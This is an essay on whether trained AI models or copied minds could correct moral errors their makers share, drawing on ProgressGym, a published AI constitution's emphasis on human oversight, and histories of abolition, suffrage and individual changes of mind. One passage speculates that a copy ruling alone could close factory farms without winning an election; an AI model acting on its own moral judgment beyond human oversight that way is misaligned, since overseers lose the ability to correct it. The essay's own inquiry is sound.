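Today's AI systems get their values from training rather than from a copied brain, often through human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this method passes on the moral blind spots of the people who give the feedback. Using many people instead of one copied mind should reduce the effect of individual quirks, but not of errors that most of them share. If the Quaker leaders of 1700 had rated answers about slavery, they would probably have trained a model to accept it.

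Feedback may also discourage a model from raising questions that would expose an error. *token and taboo*, a forum post, suggests that training models to be harmless by current norms may make them worse at questioning moral taboos. Its example is America in 1850, where it would have been taboo to say that nothing was wrong with interracial relationships. A model trained to be harmless by the norms of 1850 would presumably have avoided saying so.

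Replacing the human judges with an AI doesn't solve the problem, because the AI also learned its standards at a particular time. Claude's grading made Talkie more modern, and a judge from 2026 would pass on that year's habits.

Outsiders can read and criticise written principles, but the people who write them have blind spots too. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, acknowledges that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. It therefore asks Claude to generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over its other ethical aims. This oversight lets people correct errors that they can see and the model cannot, but it does much less about errors they share with the model, because they would not recognise them as errors.

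The constitution mostly explains its reasons instead of just listing rules, so a model that understands those reasons might apply a principle to someone the writers had overlooked, as a consistent reader of the planters' speeches on liberty might have applied them to slaves. But the same people overseeing the model would then have to decide whether it had found a real error or was mistaken.

None of these methods keeps out present-day errors. But feedback and written principles are easier to revise than a copied mind, because developers can collect new feedback or rewrite a document without having to persuade a person to change their mind.

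### Training a model for moral progress

Qiu and colleagues wanted AI systems to learn from how moral views change over time. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all in English, and trained versions of Llama 3 on text from each of nine centuries to stand in for people of that time. They used thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews to score each model on 19 dimensions. The researchers then set three challenges for methods of training an AI: keeping up with values as they change, predicting later values, and encouraging progress when the AI and the simulated people influence each other.

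One method simply retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. Another projects the trend forward. For each pair of answers, A and B, a preference for A counts as +1 and a preference for B as −1. One version of the projection assumes that the preference will keep changing by the same amount each century:

next = 2 × current − previous

If the preference is for B (−1) in one century and for A (+1) in the next, the projection for the third century is +3, a stronger preference for A than in either earlier century.

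Projection did not reliably do better than simple retraining. In the test of predicting later values, it scored 29.5 against 23.3 with one standard training technique, but 30.1 against 31.7 with another. The researchers call their results "exploratory and far from conclusive" and report that their century models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Like the models trained on novels, each century model began as a modern one.

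A more basic problem is that the prediction test gives higher scores for being closer to the values of later centuries, so it counts whatever came later as progress, even though the researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. In the table of novels, the share of completions in which a Muslim defaces a monument rose from 38 per cent in the 2000s to 48 per cent in the 2010s. The same formula would project 58 per cent for the 2020s. It would extend a growing prejudice just as it would a growing sympathy, and telling them apart requires a moral judgment that can't be derived from the trend.

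Qiu and colleagues also suggest using AI systems to help people with moral philosophy, which would rely on reasons instead of trends. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It reports a later experiment that trained a model on moral argument, with rewards based on the model's own assessments. During training, the model's answers changed from exploratory analysis to short, categorical verdicts. When prompted to reason in the style of Kant, it used slightly fewer Kantian terms than before. The paper's full title calls such models "decisive but pliable". Such a model would be a poor guide to an error its makers share, because even if it found the right answer, they could easily talk it into changing its mind.

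## How societies came to reject slavery and women's subordination

A copied mind could think through every argument against slavery on its own, but it could not rebel against itself or vote itself out of office. What it would lack by ruling alone depends on what corrected the great moral errors of the past. There are at least five candidates:

- argument, which shows people that a practice conflicts with principles they already hold;
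- testimony and resistance from the victims, who describe what they suffer, run away or rebel;
- organised pressure, such as petitions, boycotts and threats of expulsion;
- economic or political interest, when powerful people gain something by ending the practice;
- working examples of people who manage without it.

### Eighty-eight years among the Pennsylvania Quakers

The Quakers of Pennsylvania first petitioned against slavery in 1688 but did not ban owning slaves until 1776. They kept minutes, so we know much about who pressed for each step and who resisted. Local groups, called monthly meetings, sent difficult questions up to a quarterly meeting and then to the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting. Quakers tried to reach general agreement before acting, which made delay easy.

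In April 1688 four men from Germantown submitted a protest to their monthly meeting. The protest, transcribed in *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*, contains much of the case that later abolitionists made. They asked whether any reader would agree to be a slave for life. They argued that buying a stolen person was no better than stealing one, and that slaves had as much right to fight for their freedom as masters had to hold them. They also warned that slavery was giving Pennsylvania a bad name in Europe. If Christians were at liberty to treat people this way, the men wanted someone to explain why.

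Nobody did. The monthly meeting found the matter "so weighty that we think it not expedient for us to meddle" and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it on again. In September the Yearly Meeting declined to give a judgment, because slavery concerned Quakers in so many other places. Soderlund (1985), in *Quakers and Slavery*, knows of no further protest from the four men. She traces the steps that followed up to 1738, and Haverford College's *Manumitted* (2021) covers the later ones:

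| Year | Who pressed | What the Yearly Meeting did |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | Four Germantown Quakers | Declined to judge |
| 1696 | William Southeby and Cadwalader Morgan, two respected members | Advised members not to encourage slave imports |
| 1711–16 | The whole of Chester monthly meeting | Consulted London, then cautioned members against buying newly imported slaves |
| 1738 | Benjamin Lay | Repudiated him and his book |
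| 1754 | John Woolman, Anthony Benezet and their allies | Sent out a letter condemning slavery |
| 1758 | Woolman and his allies | Condemned slave trading and sent committees to visit owners |
| 1774 | Reformers, by now in control | Told owners to free their slaves as soon as they could |
| 1776 | The same reformers | Made slaveholding grounds for expulsion |

Those who resisted were mostly the leaders of the meeting, who also led the colony's government and commerce, and many of them owned slaves. According to Friends Journal's *Slavery in the Quaker World*, trade with Barbados, where thousands of Quakers lived, was a source of pride, and many English Quakers thought slavery necessary for economic development. Yet hardly any of the leaders seem to have defended slavery in writing. *George Fox*, a study of early Quaker documents, identifies George Gray as the only member of the Yearly Meeting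 whose written defence survives.

Quaker leaders used procedure to avoid banning the purchase of imported slaves. When Chester's Quakers asked for such a ban, the Yearly Meeting wrote to London for advice. In 1713 the London Quakers admitted that the slave trade broke the Golden Rule but refused to forbid members to take part in it. In 1715 the Yearly Meeting told Chester's Quakers to stop judging their fellow members. It gave way slightly in 1716, but described its new advice as "only caution and not Censure".

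The leaders also controlled what members could publish. Soderlund reports that the Quaker overseers of the press approved nothing against slavery until 1753, so an abolitionist had to either stay quiet or risk expulsion. John Farmer, an English visitor, spoke out, calling for Quakers to free all their slaves. The Quakers of Newport disowned him, ending his membership, and in 1718 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting took their side.

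Woolman stayed and worked from within. He drafted an essay against slaveholding in 1746, when he was 26, but did not submit it to the overseers until 1754. Kaharas, in *Some Considerations*, notes that the essay and the Yearly Meeting's 1754 letter both rest mainly on the Golden Rule. The Germantown petitioners had relied on the same rule 66 years earlier, so a better argument is unlikely to explain why the meeting finally acted.

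By then, far fewer of the meeting's leaders owned slaves. Quaker politicians had also given up their seats in the colonial assembly rather than support the war that broke out in the 1750s. Sottile argues in *The Act of Manumission*, a student journal article, that this left the meeting as the last place where wealthy Quakers had influence. When the meeting barred slave traders from leadership in 1758, it threatened influence that these Quakers badly wanted to keep.

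The effect of economic interest is less clear. According to EBSCO's account of the movement, German immigrants looking for work removed the demand for slaves. Sottile thinks that immigration made slaves cheaper, so craftsmen bought more of them even as the rich freed theirs. Sottile also thinks that the committees that visited owners succeeded mainly with those who could afford to free their slaves, while craftsmen whose profit depended on one enslaved worker had more to lose and received fewer visits. The evidence is thin, partly because the wills Sottile uses come from people of every religion, but it would be surprising if cost had made no difference.

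Even the ban of 1776 took effect slowly. The meeting expelled nobody for slaveholding until 1778. Some owners signed papers that promised children freedom only when they grew up, as an archivist explains in Friends Journal's *Inside Haverford's Manumission Archives*. A five-year-old in 1776 might have had to wait until 1792 to be freed.

The people whom Quakers enslaved had no formal say in the reform. The Quaker case suggests that a community can correct a grave error without giving its victims a vote, if enough insiders keep objecting. But the victims' absence probably affected the terms. Soderlund finds that the reformers won only after diluting their goals, and that they left later abolitionists a gradual, paternalistic and segregationist model.

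The long delay is a reason not to rely on a copy to correct itself. The Quaker leaders heard a good argument against slavery in 1688 and put off answering it, but none of them were still in charge in 1776. A copy could stay in charge and keep making the same excuses for much longer.

### Britain, Haiti and 1.5 million signatures

Benezet, a Philadelphia teacher, helped carry the Quaker campaign to Britain. He filled his pamphlets with reports from explorers and slave traders, and wrote to people such as the Methodist leader John Wesley, according to Christian History Institute's *Seeking freedom*. Many of his British readers needed little persuading that slavery was cruel. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who wrote *Moral Capital*, a history of how British abolitionism began, found many people who learned about the slave trade, felt horrified and did nothing. In *Making Sense of Moral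 Change*, an interview about the book, Brown compares them with people today who think eating animals is wrong but eat them anyway.

Brown thinks the American Revolution helped turn this discomfort into politics. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Both sides had found it convenient to say little about slavery while they shared an empire, but now each could use it to embarrass the other. In 1787 activists founded a society to abolish the British slave trade. The House of Commons passed a measure against the trade in 1792, but the House of Lords blocked it, and Parliament did not outlaw the trade until 1807.

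Meanwhile, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had abolished slavery by force. They rose in 1791, overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas, and founded independent Haiti in 1804. Slaves had rebelled throughout history, but never with such lasting success. Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that it is surprising anyone rebelled at all, given that owners might punish disobedience by cutting off an arm or severing a hamstring.

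The historian David Brion Davis writes in The New York Review of Books that the French Revolution embarrassed British abolitionists because it linked emancipation with dangerous radicals. But when Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies, British abolitionists could present their cause as patriotic.

The law of 1807 ended the British slave trade but freed none of the slaves already in the colonies. Many campaigners had expected slavery to decline once the supply stopped. William Wilberforce, their leader in parliament, wrote that same year that the slaves were not yet ready for freedom, as the Acton Institute recounts. When slavery did not decline, campaigners tried to make it milder, but Caribbean owners refused to cooperate. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica. In the last months of the campaign 1.5 million Britons signed petitions for emancipation,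 and in 1833 Parliament voted to free about 800,000 people. It paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and none to the slaves, most of whom had to keep working for their old masters for another four years without pay.

### Which cause did the work?

By 1833 all five candidate causes were operating at once, so the British case alone does not show which mattered most. Britain's economic interests would have favoured keeping slavery, since its slave system was still expanding when Parliament outlawed the slave trade. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in 1944 that Britain abandoned slavery because its Caribbean colonies were in economic decline. Davis reports that this theory was completely undermined by later research, including that of Seymour Drescher, who called abolition "econocide". Politicians could still have had other selfish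 reasons for ending slavery.

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue in *A Better Ape* (2022) that much moral progress comes from *consistency reasoning*, in which people notice that they judge two similar cases differently and revise one of the judgments. For example, a Quaker who dreaded being captured at sea and sold into slavery might have looked for a relevant difference between himself and an African who had suffered this. If he found none, he would have had to change his mind about slavery or accept that he had no good reason for his view. Kumar and Campbell think people reason their way to greater equality under the right conditions, especially when they learn more about what others are like and how much those others suffer.

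Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, find the evidence for this theory very weak. In the experiments that Kumar and Campbell cite, people considered imaginary choices between one death and five. In one experiment, first considering whether to push a man to his death changed how people judged a less direct killing, but only by about half a point on a seven-point scale, a far smaller change than coming to reject slavery. To show that reasoning changed minds in a historical case, a researcher would need records showing that the same people learned new facts before they changed their moral views, and that something else, such as pressure to conform, did not cause both changes. Nobody has such records for the eighteenth century.

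Rehren and Blunden point out that reasoning could still change moral views indirectly. A few people might reason their way to a better view, and everyone else might adopt it because of law, fashion or admiration for those few. If moral progress usually happens like this, a copied mind might have nobody to imitate, so it would have to be one of the few who reason their way to a better view.

The philosopher Nigel Pleasants thinks people kept slaves because they could not conceive of doing without slavery, rather than because they failed to see that it was wrong. His explanation is close to Bernard Williams's account of the Greeks, and it fits some of the history well. People had been calling slavery unnatural since antiquity, but Britons in the 1780s also had a working example of the alternative, because their own farms and workshops ran on wage labour. His theory has more trouble explaining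 why they acted in the 1780s rather than the 1740s, when wage labour was already normal.

Brown argues that people had to gain something besides a clear conscience from opposing slavery. He says Quakers used the cause to strengthen their identity as a separate people, and evangelicals, as HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) puts it, wanted to make piety fashionable. Brown thinks almost every abolitionist except Benezet had some other purpose that mattered at least as much, but he does not consider them insincere. He also thinks abolition was unlikely. One reason, as 80,000 Hours summarises it, is that if abolition had been bound to happen, we would expect several lasting movements to have started independently, but there was only one. Haiti complicates this claim, because its people ended slavery decades before Britain did, without waiting for a movement of sympathetic outsiders. Crooked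 Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* similarly complains that William MacAskill, who relied on Brown's research, gives so much credit to moral reformers that he leaves out revolution, war and the money paid to slaveowners.

In *The Honor Code*, Appiah attributes the end of duelling, the binding of Chinese girls' feet and slavery to honour. He argues that the moral arguments against these practices had long been familiar without changing what people did, and that each practice ended when it became shameful. In Britain, abolition became a matter of national pride, northern cities competed to send the biggest petitions, and workers came to feel that slavery insulted everyone who laboured for a living. In one rural area south of Beijing, 99 per cent of women had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919, according to a study that Appiah cites. No family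 could easily stop alone, because an unbound daughter might never find a husband. Reform required parents to agree both to leave their daughters' feet alone and to let their sons marry women with unbound feet.

Davis admires Appiah's book but thinks it underrates argument. Many people in Britain, France and America did not encounter the case against slavery until the late eighteenth century, so its earlier failure to persuade does not show that it was weak. The Quaker press rules support Davis. For decades the overseers kept antislavery writing out of print, which suggests they thought it could do harm.

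Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues in Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson* that powerful people reason with a bias towards their own interests until somebody they have wronged makes it hard for them to continue. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than free workers in the North. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping north and free workers did not travel south to become slaves, so anyone who paid attention to where people were going could see that the slaveholders were wrong.

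Anderson uses the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet to show that good intentions and intelligence do not remove the bias. In 1781 Condorcet argued for abolishing slavery, but so gradually that most slaves would have waited decades, because he feared for the economy and the owners' fortunes. When he argued for women's rights, he wanted them granted immediately. Anderson concludes that he accepted a long delay for black slaves but not for white women. Emancipation would also have cost much more than letting women vote, so bias may not be the whole explanation. Still, a copy of Condorcet would probably have freed the slaves much later than they would have freed themselves.

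After emancipation, former slaves had some power to influence the terms of their freedom. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all had to work out what free labour would mean in practice. Anderson finds that in each place freed people won more freedom by contesting the rules than many white abolitionists would have given them on principle. This is some of the best evidence for her view, because these abolitionists already agreed that slavery was wrong and still got the details wrong.

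Anderson's theory is weaker as a complete explanation of abolition. According to Brown, the British abolitionists got the slave trade banned without really asking enslaved people what they wanted. Resistance to slavery and moral criticism of it were also much older than abolition. Unlike earlier societies, Britain in the 1780s had a lasting organisation of people who were not slaves themselves, who had political reasons to act and a public that could read their pamphlets. The evidence does not support one cause over all the others, but it strongly suggests that a good argument is not enough by itself.

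### What changed when women could vote

Women's suffrage is a useful second test because women, unlike most slaves, could often publish their complaints before they had any political power. In the 1830s the English writer Caroline Norton lost access to her three young sons when her marriage broke down, because the law gave a father almost complete control of his children. She wrote pamphlets about it, and in 1839 an all-male parliament passed a law allowing mothers to ask a court for custody of children under seven. Later parliaments, also elected only by men, gave married women the right to keep their own earnings and property.

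Women could achieve something through testimony and argument without the vote, but progress was slow and depended on men's goodwill. Under an 1857 law, an English husband could divorce his wife for adultery alone, while a wife had to prove adultery and a further offence, such as cruelty. Women objected to this for decades. Parliament gave the vote to most women over thirty in 1918, opened the professions to women in 1919, made the grounds for divorce equal in 1923, and in 1925 told courts to favour neither parent's claim when deciding custody. In 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men.

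The timing suggests, but does not prove, that politicians paid more attention to women once women could vote them out. The First World War had also changed what people thought women could do, and the earlier reforms show that the law was already changing. Some inequalities lasted long after women won the vote. Parliament did not pass a general equal pay law until 1970, and English courts did not fully accept that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife until 1991.

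The possible effect of working examples is easier to see in Switzerland, where male voters had to approve women's suffrage in a referendum. In 1959 they rejected it by about two to one, although women in New Zealand had been voting since 1893 and women in every neighbouring country except Liechtenstein could vote. In 1971 Swiss men accepted it by a similar margin. Between the two votes, several cantons had let women vote in local elections, with no obvious harm. Men may have found an example in the next canton harder to dismiss than one abroad, though opinion was also changing on many other subjects in the 1960s.

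Women also disagreed with one another. In 1889 more than a hundred prominent British women signed a public appeal against female suffrage. A copied mind that sincerely tried to consult women, and asked respectable ones, could easily have concluded that women were content. Anderson would answer that it should have looked at what women did when they were free to choose, and very few campaigned to give up the vote once they had it.

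John Stuart Mill's writing probably did less to drive the suffrage movement than is popularly believed. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* treats the popular account as one of several tempting stories that give philosophers too much credit. Mill's book made the case well, and women's organisations used it, but his own attempt to change the law failed by a wide margin. British women first got the vote in national elections after another half century of meetings, petitions, prison sentences and hunger strikes.

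### Victims who cannot protest

If the powerful correct a moral error only after the oppressed contest it, they are unlikely to correct one about animals. A pig can struggle and scream, which is evidence about its wishes much as a slave's escape was. But it cannot contradict a farmer who says it is comfortable, warn other pigs about the slaughterhouse or organise a strike. Farmers also have no reason to fear a revolt by their pigs, whereas even slaveowners who cared nothing about their slaves had reason to fear one.

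Correction must come from people who reflect on what they are doing, or from advocates who make them think about it. Some evidence suggests this can work. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, before it freed the slaves, and many countries now have laws that protect animals, children and the environment. Animals and young children did not win these laws through mass resistance, so morality can improve in ways other than the one Anderson describes in the case of slavery.

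But the overall record is discouraging. According to the same essay on moral philosophy, people were already speaking up for animals thousands of years ago, and humanity has since invented the factory farm. Laws against cruelty have mostly restricted treatment that few people benefited from, such as beating a horse in the street, and have done much less to restrict treatment that makes food cheaper.

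Some methods from the campaign against slavery can still help. Abolitionists distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Brown explains that they wanted to show people what everybody knew but preferred not to think about. Animal advocates use hidden cameras for the same purpose. If Pleasants is right, a cheap and convincing substitute for meat might do even more, since people could then condemn slaughter without giving anything up. But somebody would have to invent the substitute, and others would have to be free to sell it.

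Several other practices that may be moral errors today have victims who cannot protest. Future people cannot object to the risks we take with their lives. If abortion is a grave wrong, its victims can never speak against it. Some people with advanced dementia cannot describe how a care home treats them. Prisoners and the very poor can speak and organise, but many prisoners cannot vote, and poor foreigners cannot vote in the rich countries whose policies affect them.

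AI systems do not fit neatly into either group. They can produce fluent complaints or assurances that they are content, but developers influence both through training. If they have interests that matter, their words alone will not be reliable evidence of what those interests are.

Listening to victims can even make some errors worse, because it favours people who can speak, and a ruler who trusted only testimony would always side with them. A woman can explain what an unwanted pregnancy would do to her life and a fetus can't explain anything, whether or not abortion is wrong. Today's taxpayers have the same advantage over people who will live in 2200.

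A copy ruling alone would be at less of a disadvantage in correcting errors like factory farming than it would have been with slavery, since the rest of us must also correct them without hearing from the victims. It might even do better than we would, because if it came to believe that pigs matter, it could close the factory farms within a few years without first winning an election. But if it didn't come to believe that, the pigs' advocates would have only arguments to use against it, as the Germantown petitioners against slavery did in 1688.

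## How far adults revise their own moral views

If nobody can vote a copied mind out of office or protest against it, its errors last until it changes its own mind. Defenders of copying reply that people, unlike written rules, can change their minds. John Newton, who had commanded slave ships, later campaigned against the slave trade, and Benjamin Franklin, who had sold slaves through his newspaper, became president of an abolition society.

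How much this helps depends on what changed such people and on how many others change too.

### John Newton and the thirty-three years

In 1788 the English clergyman John Newton made what he called a public confession in *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*. As a young man he had spent about eighteen months among white slave traders on the African coast, where he was "in effect, though without the name, a Captive and a Slave". He became a committed Christian during a storm on the voyage home in 1748. He then went back to Africa as a ship's mate, and from 1750 he commanded three slaving voyages. He was about to sail on a fourth in 1754 when a sudden illness made him give up the ship.

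John Newton knew what the slave trade involved. He had seen men chained in pairs for months, whipped until they could no longer groan, and tortured with thumbscrews. Yet he wrote, "I never had a scruple upon this head at the time", and added that no friend had ever suggested one. He found the work disagreeable but thought that God had assigned it to him and that his only duty was to treat the slaves as humanely as his own safety allowed.

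Newton therefore had the facts, some experience of captivity, and a religion that told him to treat others as he wished them to treat him. After 1754 he no longer earned his living on slave ships, though he kept money invested in the slaving business of his former employer, Joseph Manesty. One hope is that a copied mind would see more clearly once it no longer profited from its template's way of life. Newton's case tests that hope only imperfectly, because he could still profit from the trade. He took more than thirty-three years to condemn it in print. In his 1764 autobiography he compared his old job to a gaoler's and said that the chains had sometimes shocked him, but he didn't call the trade wrong.

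By 1788 other people had made the slave trade a hard subject for Newton to avoid. William Wilberforce had come to him for advice in 1785, and activists had founded a society against the trade in 1787. Newton wrote that his testimony might not be needed, since many able writers had already exposed the trade, but that silence at such a time would be "criminal". He blamed "inattention and interest" for his own long delay and the nation's. He did not say when he had privately changed his mind, and it may have been years earlier.

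### Benjamin Franklin and the schoolchildren

Benjamin Franklin encountered the arguments against slavery early, because he printed them. Juhnke recounts in *Benjamin Franklin's View of the Negro and Slavery* that Franklin published Ralph Sandiford's antislavery book in about 1729 and Benjamin Lay's about eight years later. Over the same period, his newspaper carried advertisements for slaves, with instructions for buyers to "inquire of the printer". In a 1751 essay, he opposed slavery, but on the grounds that slaves cost more than English workmen, made white children lazy and would "darken" America's population. He also wrote that almost every slave was a thief "by Nature".

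In 1757 a London charity asked Franklin to help set up schools for black children in the colonies. Liberty Fund's *Benjamin Franklin and Slavery, Part Two* (2023) dates his visit to one of them, in Philadelphia, to December 1763. He wrote that the children learned as quickly and remembered as well as white children, and that he now had a higher opinion of black people's natural abilities than before. That one visit seems to have been enough to change his mind. When he reissued his essay in 1769, he changed his remark that slaves were thieves by nature to say that slavery made them thieves, and cut the passage about darkening America. Jefferson had said that evidence of black people's talents would change his mind, but it apparently never did.

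But Franklin wavered in his new opinion under pressure. In January 1770, answering an English abolitionist who had called Americans hypocrites, he wrote that most slaves were "of plotting Disposition, dark, sullen, malicious, revengeful and cruel". Juhnke suggests that Franklin wrote the revised essay as a philosopher and the reply as a spokesman for the colonies. He became president of the Pennsylvania Abolition Society in 1787, at 81, when he no longer had to defend America to foreigners. In February 1790 the society petitioned Congress to end the slave trade and restore the slaves' liberty. In March, less than a month before he died, Franklin published a parody of a congressman's defence of slavery.

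The presidency came 24 years after the school visit and 58 years after the printing of Sandiford's book. Teaching American History's *An Address to the Public* concludes that nobody can document what changed Franklin. It suggests the school as one possibility. Another is the escape of King, an enslaved man who had gone with him to England. Franklin found King working for a woman who was teaching him to read, and sold him to her. Juhnke puts more weight on Franklin's friendships with abolitionists and philanthropists. It is also unclear how far his private conduct changed. Juhnke thought that Franklin's slaves probably died in his care or went free, but according to the Library Company of Philadelphia, he owned slaves until 1781 and never deliberately freed one.

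### Las Casas and the licences

Bartolomé de las Casas changed his mind about slavery twice. He was a Spanish colonist in the Caribbean who became a priest while Indians were still doing forced labour for him. In 1511 Dominican friars on Hispaniola began to preach against this system, and one of them refused Las Casas absolution. He gave up his Indians in 1514. By his own account, he did so because of a biblical verse about offering God stolen goods, which he came across while preparing a sermon.

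Las Casas then spent decades defending the Indians, but in doing so he did great harm to Africans. In 1516 he proposed compensating colonists who lost their Indian workers by "allowing them to hold Negro and white slaves" from Castile, as quoted in *Parenthesis*, a web page on his views. In his own account, translated as *How the slave trade from Africa to the Americas began*, some colonists promised to release their Indians if he got them a dozen slaves. The crown licensed 4,000 slaves for four islands. The Indians were not freed, and more licences followed, until by his estimate ships had brought more than 100,000 Africans to the Indies.

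When he gave the advice, he believed that the Africans were lawful captives. He later learned that the Portuguese got them by raiding and by paying Africans to make war on one another, and concluded that their captivity was "as unjust as that of the Indians". He feared that neither his ignorance nor his good intentions would excuse him before God. According to Christian History Institute's *Transatlantic tragedy*, he was honest, but his devotion to the Indians stopped him from seeing where his advice would lead.

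It is uncertain how long Las Casas took to change his mind about enslaving Africans. *Parenthesis* dates the passage to 1526–29, but he kept writing the book until about 1561, and many historians put the change around 1550. It could therefore have taken anywhere from ten years to more than thirty. His is the clearest case of someone correcting himself by reasoning, since he already applied a principle to Indigenous Americans and, once he knew the facts, extended it to Africans. But the friars had pressed the principle on him first, and by the time he extended it, the slave trade no longer depended on his approval.

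### Did Kant change his mind about race?

Immanuel Kant never wrote that he had changed his mind about race, so scholars have to infer from his texts whether he did. In the 1780s he ranked four human races with whites at the top. In 1788, three years after publishing the principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, he cited with approval an argument that freed slaves would not work. Kleingeld (2007) argues in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race* that Kant gave up the ranking a few years later.

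Kleingeld's main evidence that Kant changed his mind about race is *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), in which he condemned the European powers for conquering foreign lands as if the inhabitants "counted as nothing". He now held that Europeans could settle on land other people were using only by treaty with them. In his notes for the book he condemned the slave trade, and he left the ranking of races he used to teach out of his published lectures on anthropology (1798). Kleingeld (2024), in *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship*, finds the ranking still in lecture notes from 1793–94. If she is right, Kant changed his mind within about two years, at around the age of seventy.

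Kant never said why he abandoned his ranking of races. The philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder had published evidence against such rankings in the 1780s, and Kant had responded by defining race more precisely. Kleingeld thinks Kant probably abandoned the ranking while reworking his political philosophy in the wake of the French Revolution. She adds that his views on women did not improve in the same way.

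Lu-Adler (2022, *Kant and Slavery*) does not believe that Kant ever became a racial egalitarian. She argues that most of the passages Kleingeld relies on concern other kinds of slavery, such as people signing away their own freedom or losing it by committing a crime. In her view, the slave trade troubled Kant because it contributed to wars between European states. She also notes that his essays on race were reprinted until 1799 with the insults intact.

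Scholars now widely agree that Kant turned against European colonial practices in the mid-1790s, but they still dispute his reasons and whether he gave up his ranking of races. Kleingeld argues that he gave it up. Her best argument is that Kant had once justified colonial rule by claiming that other races could not govern themselves, but later looked forward to peoples on every continent making laws together. That hope makes little sense if he still believed the claim. Her reading is more natural, but it is partly an inference from what he stopped saying. If Lu-Adler is right that Kant objected to the slave trade only because it endangered the peace of Europe, a copy of him would have dropped the objection once that danger passed.

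### Asking the same people three times

These men are famous, and three of them are remembered partly because they changed. Captains who retired from slaving and never reconsidered it are rarely written about. Others changed for the worse, as Whitefield did when his orphanage needed money. To find out how common lasting change is, researchers have to follow people they did not select for having changed.

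*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The items covered topics from abortion and race to churchgoing. Three groups of people each answered the survey three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014.

They compared two accounts of what happens when someone gives a new answer. In one, the person has really moved, and the new answer is the starting point for the next. In the other, the person has a settled view and wobbles around it, because of the week's news or a misread question. The accounts make different predictions about the third interview. If people really move, their second answer should predict the third much better than their first does. If they only wobble, both earlier answers should predict it equally well. The model is

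third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistently people answer. The important number is φ. A value of 0.5 means that people return to a settled view, and values closer to 1 mean that more of the change lasts.

For most items φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. Of the 183 items, 75 showed no sign of lasting change, including many about race, gender and abortion. The effect is small even where it exists. For example, of 2,259 people asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If none of them had lastingly changed their view, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

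On most items the share was similarly below 1 per cent, and on none did it pass 5 per cent. The items with the most change included confidence in banks and in the executive branch of government, and both institutions had themselves changed during the survey, with a financial crisis and a new president. Younger people changed more on some questions. For example, political outlook showed no sign of lasting change after the age of 30. But most items showed no consistent difference by age, and on eight items older people changed more.

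These figures probably understate how much people change. Misunderstood questions and careless answers look like wobbling, which pushes φ towards 0.5. The method also misses any shift that moves everybody the same way, because the constant α absorbs it, and four years is a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, points to growing evidence that attitudes change after major life events and argues that adults stay open to change despite the strong influence of their early years. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a later preprint, suggests that researchers have disagreed partly because they asked whether people change instead of how much. It still says researchers agree that lasting change in adulthood is uncommon for most attitudes.

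Small rates of change can add up. If 1 per cent of people changed their minds on a question every two years, and everyone was equally likely to, about 22 per cent would have changed at least once after 50 years (1 − 0.99^25) and 63 per cent after 200. A copy might last 200 years, so the second figure offers defenders of copying some comfort, but a stubborn template would be much less likely to change than the average person. The survey figures also include every lasting change, both *moral growth*, which corrects an error, and *value drift*, which a person undergoes for no good reason.

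### Same-sex marriage

A society's average opinion can shift a long way even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger ones replace them. Sociologists call this *cohort replacement*. To separate it from changes of mind, they compare the views of people born in the same years at different dates. If Americans born in the 1940s favoured something more in 2006 than in 1988, some of them probably changed their minds.

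Put as a formula, the split is roughly

change in average opinion = (b × years elapsed) + (c × rise in average birth year)

where b is the yearly change among people born at the same time, and c is the difference in opinion between people born one year apart. The first part of the sum is change within people's lives and the second is cohort replacement.

The sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach applied this method to American support for same-sex marriage, which rose from about one person in nine in 1988 to about one in three in 2006. Roughly two-thirds of the rise came from people changing their minds. Kiley and Vaisey, who followed individuals over time, also found lasting changes of mind on all six of their questions about gay rights. In contrast, support for legalising marijuana was also rising fast but seems to have grown mostly through cohort replacement.

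A study of American surveys from 1972 to 2004 by Nicholas Danigelis and colleagues found that people over 60 often changed their views more than people under 40 on questions about civil liberties and subordinate groups, usually towards greater tolerance. This is the best survey evidence that ordinary adults, including older ones, can revise a moral view on a large scale.

In a 2013 Pew Research Center poll, 28 per cent of supporters of same-sex marriage said they had once opposed it. The most common reason they gave for changing their minds, cited by about a third of them, was that they knew someone who was gay. Rob Portman, a Republican senator who had voted in 1996 against federal recognition of same-sex marriages, announced his support in 2013, two years after his son came out to him. Kiley and Vaisey also point to political leaders, since President Obama and many other Democrats endorsed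 same-sex marriage during the years of their survey.

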